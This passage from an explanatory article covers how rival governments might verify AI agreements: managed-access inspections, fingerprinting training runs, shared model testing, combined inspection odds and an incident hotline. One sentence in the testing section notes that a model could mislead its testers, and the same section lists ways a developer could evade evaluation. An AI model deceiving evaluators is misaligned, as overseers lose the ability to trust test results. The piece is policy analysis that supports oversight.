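Both countries would worry about spying, since inspectors might learn a company's methods or leave something behind in its computers. International chemical weapons inspectors face a similar problem and use "managed access", which lets a host cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go while still answering their questions. The same approach could work for counting chips, but it would be harder to use for checking software because the secret and the evidence may be in the same file.

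### Checking a training run

A developer that opened its doors could still lie about what it had trained. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check, which works roughly like this:

1. During training, software on the chips occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model's parameters.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at different stages.
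3. Inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and ask for the matching parts of the record.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same model.

If the results match, the record is probably genuine, and inspectors can use it to calculate how much computing the run used. They could also check whether the developer left out forbidden data, such as material on weapons.

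Researchers have demonstrated parts of this method on small models, and some advanced chips can already prove which software they are running. Rival governments have not used such a system. Different chips give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so inspectors must be able to tell whether a mismatch comes from the hardware or from a false record. The method also does not cover chips without the monitoring software.

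Limits on AI self-improvement may be harder to check. A limit on large training runs would catch a developer making one enormous model, but a developer using AI to design better AI might run thousands of small experiments, each far below the limit. To check compliance with a speed limit like the one Amodei proposes, inspectors would have to know what a company's AI agents were working on and how much they contributed, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

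### Testing each other's models

Shared evaluation would detect dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the models that developers submitted. It is closer to being usable than the other methods, because American, British and Chinese institutes already test models, including foreign ones with open weights. The institutes could run identical tests and compare results without exchanging secret models.

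The main weakness of testing is that a developer can keep a model hidden from the testers. A company could also submit a weaker version or retrain the model after the test. The model could mislead the testers, a danger TC260 also recognizes. Access to the training record and the model's internal workings would help, but it would expose more secrets.

Testers would need to be careful about what they shared. A detailed test for hacking or biological weapons risks can teach people how to hack or make such weapons, so the first exchanges should probably cover scoring methods and safeguards. Results that revealed exactly how close the two countries were in AI could also encourage them to race.

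Combining verification methods would be safer than relying on any one of them, because a hidden project would have to conceal its chips, power supply, building and skilled staff. If quarterly inspections each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a cheater, the cheater would have about a 6 percent chance of going undetected for a year. That may be good enough when a year of cheating gains little, but if AI is improving itself, the cheater might need only three months and face a single inspection.

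### Agreements that need little checking

Some agreements are worth making without inspections, because neither country gains much by cheating. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests parallel exercises in which each government works through the same imaginary AI accident. A government that did the exercise badly would mostly harm itself. Countries would also gain little by cheating on agreements to use a common vocabulary for AI risks or to exchange methods for testing safeguards.

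It would be almost impossible to verify by inspection that humans control a country's nuclear weapons, but leaders have their own reasons for not letting software start a nuclear war. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to extend the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022, so Russia is the important addition. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). That dialogue would be a natural place to ask Putin to join the Lima statement.

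The understanding on other military AI is less secure. Armed forces can gain a lot from faster decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer considered an attack or simply approved whatever the software recommended. Even without inspections, the understanding may discourage the most reckless uses, but neither country should assume the other is complying when it plans its defenses.

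The incident channel needs little verification to be useful, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also keep quiet about an AI accident out of embarrassment, or because a warning would reveal a flaw that the other side could exploit. Abiri also points out that an alert helps only after something has gone wrong.

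Yet the channel could provide evidence of each government's honesty that speeches can't. Victims and journalists often discover AI incidents eventually, as Hugging Face did in July. Each government could then compare the other's reports with what became public, and check how long the warnings took to arrive. After a few incidents, both would have a record of whether the other side reports truthfully even when the truth is embarrassing.
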